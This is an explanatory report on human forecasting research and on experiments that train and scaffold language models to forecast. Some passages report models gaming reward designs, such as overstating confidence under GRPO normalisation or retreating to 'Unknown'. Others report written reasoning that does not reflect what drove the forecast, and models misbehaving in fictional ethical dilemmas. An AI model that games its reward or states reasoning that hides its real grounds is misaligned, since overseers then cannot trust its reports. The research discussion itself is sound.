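The link with intelligence also weakened over time. The correlation with Raven's matrices fell from 0.22 over the first 50 questions to 0.10 over the last 50. Mellers and colleagues had proposed beforehand that such a fall would suggest practice can even out differences in ability. But the project also found that returning volunteers did no better than newcomers, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The correlation may instead have fallen because the later questions were of a different kind.

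#### How the predictors fit together

Mellers and colleagues then fitted a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. They combined the reasoning tests into one hidden score for intelligence, and the two quizzes into one for political knowledge. Each predictor could be linked to accuracy directly, or through how often people updated their forecasts and how long they deliberated.

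In this model, one extra unit of intelligence was directly associated with 0.24 more units of accuracy. It was also associated with 0.34 more units of updating, and each unit of updating was associated with 0.35 more units of accuracy, which adds 0.34 × 0.35 = 0.12. Updating therefore accounted for about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy, and about 40% of the link between political knowledge and accuracy. Teamwork was linked to accuracy directly and through both updating and deliberation. Training and open-mindedness had only direct links.

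When the researchers used only each person's first forecast on a question, the link between updating and accuracy disappeared, but the other links remained. Frequent updaters were no more accurate than similar people at the start of a question but did better later, presumably because they took in the news.

Intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the variation in accuracy, the two measures of behaviour explained 29%, and everything combined explained 41%. The 41% figure would be lower on new data, and it requires knowing how people behaved during the tournament. The model also assumes the direction of each link. Better-informed people may update more because they know more, or because they enjoy politics and would read the news anyway.

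### Measuring open-mindedness

The tournament measured actively open-minded thinking with a seven-item questionnaire. People rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with statements such as "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." Agreeing with "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers the score. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) reproduces the full questionnaire.

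The respectable answers are easy to spot, and the volunteers averaged 5.9 out of 7. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, which describes a newer eleven-item version, acknowledges that the scale records what people believe about good thinking and is "not a measure of thinking itself".

The word "beliefs" in the questionnaire is also a problem. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, suspect that religious people take it to mean their faith, while secular people think of something easier to give up. They report that when other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between open-mindedness and religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20.

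In Stanovich's own test battery, the scale helped to predict scores on 17 of 20 tests of rational thinking after allowing for cognitive ability. But people with high scores are no less prone to "myside bias", the tendency to produce and favour arguments for their own side, although this is what one would most expect the scale to predict. Stanovich and Toplak call this a paradox. A simpler reading is that many people sincerely approve of open-mindedness and do not notice when they lack it.

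#### Why open-minded people might forecast better

Haran and colleagues ran three online experiments to find out how open-mindedness helps. In the first, 183 people saw a jumble of objects on a screen for four seconds and had to say which type was most common. They could look again as often as they liked. People who scored higher on open-mindedness looked more often and gave more accurate answers, and the extra looks accounted for their greater accuracy.

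In the second experiment, the researchers fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight, and open-mindedness no longer predicted accuracy. This suggests that open-minded people gather more information but don't make better use of it. However, participants had no prior opinions about the objects, so the task couldn't test how fairly they weigh evidence against their own views.

The third experiment was closer to forecasting. Two hundred people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past season, and could ask for up to ten facts about each game. More open-minded people asked for more facts. They did better on the six games won by the team with the better record, but not on the four upsets, where people who gathered more facts did worse. This is almost inevitable, because the facts mostly point to the favourite. The separate analyses don't show whether asking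 for more facts improves accuracy over all ten games, which is what a forecaster needs to know.

The tournament offers little support for this explanation. Open-mindedness correlated at only 0.05 with both updating and deliberation time. Neither directly measures how much people read, so the explanation could still be right.

#### Would teaching it help?

We can't infer from these correlations whether teaching people to be more open-minded would make them more accurate. Open-minded people may forecast better because of their education, curiosity or patience. A course might also teach people to give the approved answers without changing how they think. Even if the whole correlation of 0.10 were causal, a course that moved someone from the 50th to the 84th percentile in open-mindedness would raise their accuracy only from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

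Haran and colleagues mention two courses from the 1980s, one of them eight months long, that improved students' thinking, but leave open whether such courses would improve forecasts. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a course in open-mindedness or an equally demanding course on something else, then score their forecasts. The Good Judgment Project's randomised training included warnings against ignoring contrary evidence, but these were only one part of the training.

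### Superforecasters in the laboratory

If good judgment is a real ability, people who have it should also do well on tasks other than forecasting. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave two online surveys to superforecasters, regular forecasters and undergraduates. The first survey had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

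The surveys tested judgments against three standards that can be applied before outcomes are known. Judgments are coherent if they obey the rules of logic and probability, consistent if similar cases get similar answers, and discriminating if different cases get different answers.

To test consistency and discrimination, the researchers asked people what number they would attach to phrases such as "likely" in sentences about events such as China seizing a disputed reef, and the lowest and highest numbers each phrase could plausibly mean. Superforecasters put more distance between "almost impossible" and "almost certain" than the other groups did. They also gave narrower ranges, significantly so in all ten comparisons in the second survey and five of ten in the first. But a phrase should also mean the same thing whatever the event, and the event affected superforecasters' interpretations about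 as much as everyone else's.

The tests of coherence had right answers. The table shows the percentage of each group who found them.

| Task | Superforecasters | Regular forecasters | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the pair of facts that distinguishes two suspects | 41 | 36 | 32 |
| Choose the more informative of two medical tests | 77 | 63 | 54 |
| Decline a test that could not change the treatment | 71 | 63 | 38 |
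| Probability problem: cracked engine part | 46 | 19 | 6 |
| Probability problem: die and urns | 34 | 13 | 5 |
| Probability problem: breast cancer | 40 | 18 | 11 |
| Probability problem: jars of cookies | 55 | 28 | 28 |
| Probability problem: HIV test | 78 | 49 | 44 |

Superforecasters clearly did better than both other groups at choosing the better medical test and on all five probability problems. They tied with both groups on the first task, where guessing at random would succeed a third of the time. They also tied with regular forecasters on declining the useless test.

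In the cancer problem, one woman in a hundred has the disease, and a scan detects 80% of cancers but also gives a false alarm for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and about 95 without it get a positive scan, so a woman with a positive scan has an 8 in 103 chance of having cancer, or just under 8%. Most superforecasters got this wrong, and their wrong answers were no closer than the wrong answers in the other groups. Evidently people can forecast very well without being able to do this calculation reliably.

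Mellers and colleagues combined all the tasks into one score for each survey. These scores had correlations of 0.46 and 0.60 with being a superforecaster, and they conclude that good judgment may be more unified than psychologists had thought. That conclusion seems too strong, because comparing an elite group with undergraduates exaggerates a correlation, and the separate standards had an average correlation of only 0.20 with each other. The regular forecasters had also worked alone and received no training in probability, which could explain some of the gap on the probability problems.

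More importantly, the comparisons did not adjust for intelligence. Superforecasters score higher than other forecasters on intelligence tests, and intelligent people tend to do better on puzzles of this kind. The study shows that skill at forecasting goes along with other skills, but not whether a distinct faculty of judgment connects them.

### Rationality and intelligence

Keith Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests miss something as important as what they measure, namely rational thinking. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) defines this as holding beliefs that fit the evidence and acting well on one's goals. Its best-known example is a question from the Cognitive Reflection Test. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people, including many students at top universities, say that the ball costs 10p. The answer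 is 5p. Almost anyone who checked would find it, but the people who say 10p lack the inclination to check. Intelligence tests rarely measure this inclination, because their questions make it plain what to work out and seldom have a tempting wrong answer.

Stanovich and West report correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and scores on tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Myside bias was almost unrelated to intelligence in university students. Other errors, such as neglecting base rates, were also largely unrelated to intelligence when each person saw only one version of a problem and so could not tell what the researchers were comparing.

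The main reply uses Stanovich's own data. He and two colleagues later built a full rationality test with 20 parts. In a review of their book *The Rationality Quotient*, Ritchie (2017) points out that the total score correlated at 0.695 with a short set of verbal ability tests, which means the two shared about 48% of their variation. Ritchie expects the overlap to grow with a fuller intelligence test and better statistics. *General Mental Ability and Decision-Making Competence* similarly finds that scores on a widely used decision-making test are largely indistinguishable from general mental ability.

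The low and high correlations do not contradict each other. A single reasoning puzzle is a poor measure of anything, and adding up many puzzles cancels much of the error. Suppose 20 tests each have a correlation of 0.35 with intelligence and of 0.20 with one another. Their total then has a correlation with intelligence of

0.35 × √20 / √(1 + 19 × 0.20) = 0.71

which is almost exactly what Ritchie found surprising. So intelligence may say little about whether someone will fall for a particular trap, and quite a lot about how many traps they will fall for overall.

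Better measurement does not remove the whole difference between rationality and intelligence, though. In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) tested 331 people with a wide range of ability and estimated what several tests have in common, which removes most of the measurement error. The correlation between rationality and general intelligence was 0.54. They used only four rationality tests, and not all of these reflected a common ability, so the exact figure could easily change with other tests. The result is still the best reason to think that the two overlap heavily but are not identical.

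Part of the dispute is about how to define intelligence. Baron (2018), in *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems*, counts dispositions such as open-mindedness as part of it. On that definition, judgment can't be separate from intelligence, but training could still improve the disposition alone. Similarly, height and weight are correlated among adults, yet a diet changes only weight. The training experiments are therefore better evidence than these correlations, high or low, that judgment can improve separately.

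### From people to AI systems

Forecasters' accuracy depends heavily on what they do as well as on how able they are, and this finding is the most likely to carry over to AI. Like a person, an AI model can answer a question once or revisit it each day with fresh news. The people who run the model can choose either approach without retraining it.

The questionnaires are much less useful. A model that has read thousands of essays praising open-mindedness will agree that people should revise their beliefs, but its agreement is weak evidence that it revises its own forecasts when given contrary evidence, so a test would have to examine the forecasts themselves.

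A larger difference between people and models is that a person's intelligence stays roughly the same during a tournament. So when trained volunteers forecast better than untrained ones, a rise in general ability probably wasn't the reason. Training a model changes the same internal numbers it uses for coding and mathematics, so its other abilities can change at the same time, and researchers have to test those.

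Correlations among models are also hard to compare with those among people, because models differ far more in ability than a group of graduates does. Suppose ability affected models' forecasts as much as volunteers', and other influences were just as strong, but ability varied five times as widely among models. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.29 among the volunteers would become 0.83 among the models. Forecasting skill could therefore correlate closely with general capability across AI systems even if the two were as separate as they are in people.

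## Experiments that train language models on how events turned out

Researchers can test whether forecasting judgment improves separately from other abilities by training one model to forecast and then measuring everything that changed. Correlations across models cannot settle this question. Since 2025 several groups have trained models to forecast using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm makes attempts like the more successful ones more likely. The models became better forecasters, but few of the groups checked what else had changed.

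### How the training works

A language model's training data stop at some date. Anything that happened later is in the future as far as the model is concerned, even though researchers can look it up. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, turn this into a procedure with five steps:

1. An automated system takes news published up to a chosen date and writes yes-or-no questions about what will happen next.
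2. A separate language model reads later news and records whether each event happened. It never sees any forecasts.
3. The model in training receives a question and the earlier news, writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. It does this four times, and the attempts differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
4. A proper scoring rule compares each probability with the outcome.
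5. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Attempts that scored above the average of the four become more likely, and the others become less likely.

The scoring rule in step 4 is the logarithmic score:

reward = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Here p and y mean the same as in the Brier score. A certain and correct forecast receives a reward of zero, and every other forecast receives a negative reward. The algorithm then subtracts the average reward of the four attempts from each attempt's reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm encourages or discourages that attempt.

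Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, and the model's four attempts give 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%.

| Forecast | Reward if it happens | Advantage if it happens | Advantage if it does not | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.22 | +0.59 | −0.79 | +0.04 |
| 60% | −0.51 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.14 |
| 40% | −0.92 | −0.10 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.79 | +0.59 | −0.24 |

If the event happens, the update favours the reasoning that led to 80%, even though 60% was the right answer. Luck strongly affects any single update, but over many similar questions the 60% forecast has the highest average advantage, so training gradually moves the model towards honest probabilities.

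*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025), a master's thesis at Oxford, tested how much this luck matters. Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as the percentage chance of a "yes", and drew "yes" or "no" at random accordingly. In one run, a model rewarded on these draws did almost as well as one rewarded on the true answers. In another, it did little better than a model that received no information about the answers. Levy therefore used prediction market prices as training targets instead of outcomes. A very small model trained this way came closer to the market's prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. Matching the market is a less ambitious goal than accuracy, because the training doesn't reward a model for forecasting better than the market.

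#### A flaw in the standard algorithm

The most common algorithm for this kind of training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can teach a model to misstate its beliefs, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule.

Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's forecasts vary slightly around 80%. A small change in the forecast alters the Brier score four times as much if the event does not happen as if it does, so the rewards are four times as spread out when it does not happen. The algorithm divides by this spread, which cancels the difference. An event that does not happen then counts for only a quarter of what it should relative to one that does. This pushes the model's forecast from the correct 80% towards 0.8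 / (0.8 + 0.2/4) = 94%.

When Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division, both versions picked the right outcome about equally often. The division worsened the Brier score mainly by increasing the reliability term, which measures calibration error, and had little effect on resolution. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already dropped the division. It also limited answer length, filtered out gibberish and stopped training early if necessary, because the model could otherwise collapse into useless output.

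### Rewarding answers and rewarding confidence

Developers usually train models on mathematics with a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain that this can worsen calibration while accuracy improves, because the reward doesn't discourage confident errors. A wrong answer earns 0 whether the model claimed to be 10% or 95% sure.

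Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states an answer and its confidence, q, that the answer is correct. The reward then includes a Brier penalty:

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer now costs 0.90 at 95% confidence and only 0.01 at 10%.

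*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) compared these rewards on questions where the model had to think of the possible answers itself, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister in July 2025. A model trained on correctness alone was so badly calibrated that it would have scored better by claiming zero confidence every time. The RLCR reward improved both accuracy and calibration, but the model also learned to answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, on about 40% of questions.

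The formula shows why. If an answer has a chance a of being correct and the model honestly states q = a, its expected reward is a². A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero it would get for giving up. Chandak and colleagues added another point for each correct answer, which raises the average reward for the same guess to 0.11. The model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true confidence, because the extra point does not depend on q. With this change, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers, and accuracy rose further without worsening the Brier score.

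Training can improve both a model's accuracy and its calibration, but it has to reward each separately. Training a model only to get more answers right may make it more capable but worse at judging its own uncertainty.

### Keeping the answers hidden

These experiments only work if the model can't find out what happened. In their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of leak. Later information can get into the material the model reads, or the outcome may already be in its original training data.

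Search engines are a common source of the first kind. Websites update old articles, and a search engine may rank an article highly because of something that happened after it was published. Chandak and colleagues instead used fixed monthly snapshots of the news, and gave the model only articles from at least a month before the answer was known.

Training questions can also leak their answers. The researchers had a language model write questions from news articles, and over 40% of those that passed the early checks gave away the answer in their wording. A model trained on 30,000 uncorrected questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for clues in the question. Training on 10,000 questions that had passed all the filters produced a better forecaster than training on 30,000 that the researchers had corrected only for leaks.

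Turtel and colleagues excluded articles without a clear publication date, trained on forecasts dated up to January 2025 and tested on later ones. They state that all their training events happened after Qwen3's original training data ended. This is hard to confirm because Qwen3's developer has not published an end date for that data. The model was released only in April 2025, so the data could include some test events from early 2025. Qwen3 without the forecasting training would have had the same advantage, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement.

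Ye and colleagues kept a cleaner separation in time. They trained a model released in July 2025 on forecasts dated from August 2025 to February 2026, and tested it on events from March to May 2026.

It is weakest in an experiment by Mantic, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, described in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*. Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, but its test questions came from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Although the model had not seen the test questions, it had trained on later events and could have picked up facts about how 2025 went.

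*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem altogether by training on events that have not yet happened and rewarding the model once the outcomes are known, but this means waiting for those outcomes.

### How much forecasts improved

Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 500 generated questions and on 293 that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting website. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

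| Model | Metaculus: Brier score | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier score | Generated: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

On the Metaculus questions, training lowered the Brier score by 27% and halved the calibration error. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model hardly helped, so training must have corrected errors that the model made every time, not just random variation between attempts.

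However, the starting score of 0.247 was barely better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. Much of the improvement may also have come from calibration alone. An average gap of 0.218 implies a reliability term of at least 0.218², or about 0.047, so perfect calibration would have provided roughly 70% of the 0.068 improvement. The true share could be smaller, because chance inflates the measured gap when there are only 293 questions. Even so, the result is weaker evidence about resolution than it appears from the headline figure.

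The trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, which has seven times as many parameters. This is less surprising than it sounds, because Qwen3-235B uses only 22 billion of its parameters at a time, fewer than the smaller model's 32 billion, and had not been trained on these questions.

#### Other models and question types

Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has made public, on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. It used the Brier score as the reward because this made training more stable than the logarithmic score, whose penalties have no upper limit. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8 on Metaculus's scale, where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, one of the leading models of late 2025.

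The size of the gain depended on Mantic's system giving the model a summary of its research on each question and tools for describing how likely the event is at different times. Without these, training added only 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never matched the untrained model that had them.

Mantic's model also made different mistakes than competing models did. The best combination of five forecasts contained two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The training apparently did more than make gpt-oss-120b imitate stronger models.

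Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 50,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions to produce OpenForecaster8B. On 302 new open-ended questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster8B had a better Brier score than the much larger gpt-oss-120b, although some larger models gave more correct answers. On yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, gpt-oss-120b did clearly better. OpenForecaster8B's forecasts about events up to 2028 also contradicted one another less than Qwen3-8B's did, for instance on the chances of an event and its opposite.

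Individual answers show both more caution and better reasoning with training. One question was which country would face a new 25% American tariff. The untrained model answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through training, its answer was the same but its confidence had fallen to 60%; the correct answer was India. Another question was which tournament the American women's football team would turn to next. The untrained model answered the European Championship with 95% confidence, while the trained model correctly answered the 2027 World Cup with 40% confidence.

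#### Finding evidence or using it

Most of these experiments give the model a fixed set of articles. Ye and colleagues instead trained GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model, to search for articles itself and to forecast each event on several dates as news arrived. Many questions had several possible outcomes, so they used Brier's original scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better. The model's score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. The share of outcomes it picked correctly rose from 41.6% to 50.5% on the first set and from 51.3% to 57.9% on the second.

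Training on forecasts from several dates per event was important. A version trained on the same events with only one date each reached 0.668 on the first set. The difference between the two versions was largest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the answer was known, when a forecaster has the least news to rely on. Even the better version was still well behind the prediction market's prices.

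Ye and colleagues tested whether the model had learned to search better or to use evidence better. They saved the articles it found before and after training, then asked several models to forecast from each set without searching.

| Forecasting model | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
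| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Every model did slightly better with the articles found after training, so training had improved the search. But when the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's advantage was about four times as large as the gain from better articles. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. This resembles the finding that training people mainly reduced noise and added little information. It is also encouraging for selective gain, because stating probabilities is more specific to judgment than searching, which is useful for many other kinds of work.

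The trained model kept part of its advantage even when it was given no articles. It may have learned better default probabilities, such as lower ones for dramatic events.

### Did other abilities change?

The direct way to test whether forecasting training improves only forecasting is to run a broad set of capability tests before and after the training. Only one of the four main experiments included any tests outside forecasting.

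| Model trained | Change in forecasting | Tests outside forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 | None reported |
| gpt-oss-120b | Metaculus score from 38.6 to 45.8 | None reported |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 (0-to-2 scale) | None reported |
| Qwen3-8B | Better accuracy, calibration and consistency | Short factual questions, university-style exam questions and graduate-level science questions: calibration improved on all three |

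After Chandak and colleagues trained a model on news events, its confidence matched its accuracy better on three standard tests, SimpleQA, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. A developer could use the improvement to reduce false statements, for example by having the model reply "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%.

This is a transfer of judgment to subjects that the training did not cover, which a safety-minded developer would want. Better calibration on a science test is not a gain in scientific ability, because calibration can improve without any more correct answers. A less impressive possible explanation is that the original model was overconfident about everything and training simply made it more cautious, which would improve its calibration on almost any test. To rule this out, researchers could check whether training also made the model better at telling its right answers from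 its wrong ones, or test it on a subject where it had been too cautious.

None of the four groups reports how the training affected coding or long tasks that a model carries out on its own, two of the abilities that matter most for whether an AI system is dangerous. Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3 on just 5,120 questions, once each, in 160 updates. Qwen3 had already received extensive training in reasoning, so 160 updates on news probably didn't make it a much better programmer. If so, the trained models learned to forecast as well as systems that rank above them in general capability, while their own general capability stayed roughly the same.

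When Chandak and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older model that had never received reinforcement learning, the share of questions it answered correctly rose by 25 percentage points. A gain that large may reflect a general improvement in step-by-step reasoning, in which case training on mathematics might have improved the model's forecasts too. None of the four groups reports training a copy of its model on mathematics as a control.

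Training can also make a model worse at a related skill, such as searching for information. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with Chandak and colleagues' method, which supplies the articles, and then let the model search for itself. It used its search and reading tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Its Brier score improved on one set of questions but worsened from 0.731 to 0.765 on the other.

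A model can become better calibrated while searching less. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) included web searches in the training, and its model's searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast while its calibration improved by 30 to 40%. The two results suggest that a model learns when to stop searching if the reward depends on it, and may otherwise just search less.

### What models encode but do not state

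Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, another version of Qwen3-8B that its developer had trained to forecast, and found that it was still overconfident. They recorded the numbers the model computes internally while it writes its reasoning, and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether the forecast would prove correct. The probe's probabilities were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. The same was true for two GLM models, including GLM-4.5-Air.

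If a model already encodes a better estimate than it reports, its judgment could improve without any new knowledge. The probes are not conclusive evidence of this, because Sarfati and colleagues fitted them to thousands of answers already marked as right or wrong. Some of the improvement may just be recalibration, which a statistician could achieve using only the stated probabilities.

The results for the model's written reasoning are more troubling. Sarfati and colleagues removed articles from the prompt and measured how the forecast, the written reasoning and the probe's reading changed. In 23% of the cases where the removal strongly affected the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to match. Across all cases, the size of the change in the forecast had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in the reasoning, compared with 0.57 for the change in the probe's reading. But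 when the researchers planted false evidence in the prompt, the written reasoning concealed its influence in only 2.9% of cases.

They also made a larger model from the same family, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer before writing any reasoning. Its answers and confidence were mostly the same as after long reasoning, which improved accuracy only slightly. Developers therefore can't rely on a model's explanation to confirm that the model weighs evidence fairly. Training that makes the explanation more open-minded could leave the forecast almost unchanged.

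### Can training instil habits of thought?

The people in the Good Judgment Project learned specific, named habits, such as starting from a comparison class. Training on outcomes instead strengthens whatever the model did before a good forecast, which could be a sound general method or a trick that works on one type of question. Only a general method would help with the many important questions, especially long-range ones, that have no outcomes to train on.

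The evidence on transfer between types of question is mixed. In *FutureWorld*, several models trained on yes-or-no questions for eight days improved across a range of subjects, and on questions that required other kinds of answer. But when Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on yes-or-no questions, its Brier score on open-ended questions rose by 0.013, on a scale where higher is better. Training on open-ended questions raised that score by 0.095 but did not help with yes-or-no questions. Chandak and colleagues also found gains on world news and none on sport, although with only 20 to 37 questions per subject, these differences could be due to chance.

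A likely reason for the poor transfer is that a model can improve its score on yes-or-no questions just by learning that most proposed events do not happen. In the Metaculus tournament before the one that Mantic used, only 18.8% of such questions ended in "yes". A forecaster who knew nothing else and always said 18.8% would have scored 22.3 on the scale where Mantic's trained model scored 45.8. Knowing that most proposed events do not happen does not help a model name the next prime minister of Ukraine. The models in *FutureWorld* gathered their own information, and better research would help with any type of question.

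Research on the character of AI models offers some hints about how to teach broader habits, although it concerns ethics, not forecasting. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, tried several ways to stop older versions of Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on dilemmas similar to the test improved the models' test results but not their results in separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical problems almost eliminated its misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite a different task. Documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped.

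A disposition trained in one setting can spread to others, and the choice of training material seems to affect how far, but often the disposition does not spread. Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which aims to give models good values and conduct, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character frequently changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

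Forecasting is useful here because outcomes provide an objective check on whether a model has learned a habit. Researchers could train one copy of a model on thousands of past questions, and another to advise people on weighing evidence and to explain why base rates matter. They could then compare their forecasts in a field neither copy had practised. If the second copy did better, with no improvement in coding or mathematics, it would have acquired a general habit of good judgment separately from raw capability.

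## Experiments that improve forecasts without changing the model

Developers can also leave a model's parameters unchanged and change how they use it. They can reword its instructions, let it search for news, ask the same question ten times and average the answers, or correct its probabilities afterwards. Software that does these things is called a scaffold. Some of these methods have human counterparts, since instructions are like a training course and combining forecasts is like using a team. A scaffold doesn't change the model's own capabilities, whereas retraining might change its coding ability, for example, without anyone noticing. But the model and scaffold together may still become better at tasks besides forecasting.

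Much of the evidence comes from FutureEval, Metaculus's series of tournaments for forecasting bots. Each bot is a scaffold around one or more models. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Metaculus entered dozens of simple bots of its own. These house bots generally search the internet, give a model a prompt of about 30 lines, collect five forecasts and submit a combination of them. Most of them differ only in the model, so their results show what each model can do with very little scaffolding.

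### Better instructions

The closest counterpart to the hour of human training is an experiment by Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Mellers, in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). They gave four models from 2024 a set of 100 yes-or-no questions about events after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of 37 other prompts added an instruction. The table shows how some of these instructions changed the Brier score. Negative numbers are improvements.

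| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think in terms of how often similar events happen | −0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Answer as a superforecaster | −0.001 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose forecasts, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two effects were statistically significant, and both made forecasts worse. The two prompts about base rates had a statistically significant benefit only in a simpler analysis, which ignored that forecasts on the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

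That is weaker evidence against prompting than it seems. The models' average Brier score was about 0.216, so an improvement of 0.011 is 5%, not far below the 6 to 11% that people gained from training. A set of 100 questions was too small to confirm an effect of that size. However, a second study with longer prompts found no larger improvement. Telling models both to start from the base rate and to reason step by step had no effect, and a prompt written by superforecasters made the score worse by 0.023.

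The failure of the Bayesian prompt is surprising because Bayesian reasoning is the textbook method for revising a probability. A forecaster starts with an initial estimate and changes it according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. The prompt made the forecasts more spread out, raising their variance, Var(p) in the formula used earlier for noise in people, from 0.034 to 0.063. This adds 0.028 to the Brier score unless the forecasts also follow the outcomes more closely. The score got worse by about that much, so nearly all the extra spread was noise. Perhaps the models invented precise-looking numbers for the strength of the evidence and then relied on them. Step-by-step reasoning also spread the forecasts out, but the score improved slightly, so some of that extra spread must have been informative.

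Metaculus used a program to search for better prompts. Wilson found a statistically significant improvement for GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, and a moderate improvement for GPT-4.1. There was no improvement for DeepSeek-R1, which already reasons at length before it answers. The prompts seemed to work for other models from the same company but less well for models from other companies. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their titles did badly in this experiment and a later one, but there were few of them.

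The improvement for GPT-4.1 did not last. Metaculus had chosen the prompt because it brought the model's forecasts closer to those of the website's users. On about 350 new questions in autumn 2025, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.76 points per question (higher is better) with that prompt and 4.71 with the original.

Metaculus concludes that prompting alone can't raise a weaker model to the level of the best ones. A later result, from spring 2026, partly contradicts this. A GPT-4.1 bot with an optimised prompt came seventh among the house bots, ahead of several newer models. However, it averaged 6.84 points, compared with 11.32 for the best house bot, which used GPT-5.1, and the margins of error were wide enough that the GPT-4.1 bot's high rank could be due to luck.

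Models may still benefit from Bayesian updating when the scaffold organises it. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* describes a system in which the model keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence, and revises both after each search. The system beat the top public methods on 400 questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting test for AI systems. This model revises its forecast in response to new evidence, whereas the models in the prompt experiment had only the question. But the system also averages several attempts and recalibrates the result, so updating may not account for most of its advantage.

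### Averaging and teamwork

Averaging several forecasts always improves on the average score of the individual forecasts. For any question,

average of (pᵢ − y)² = (p̄ − y)² + average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

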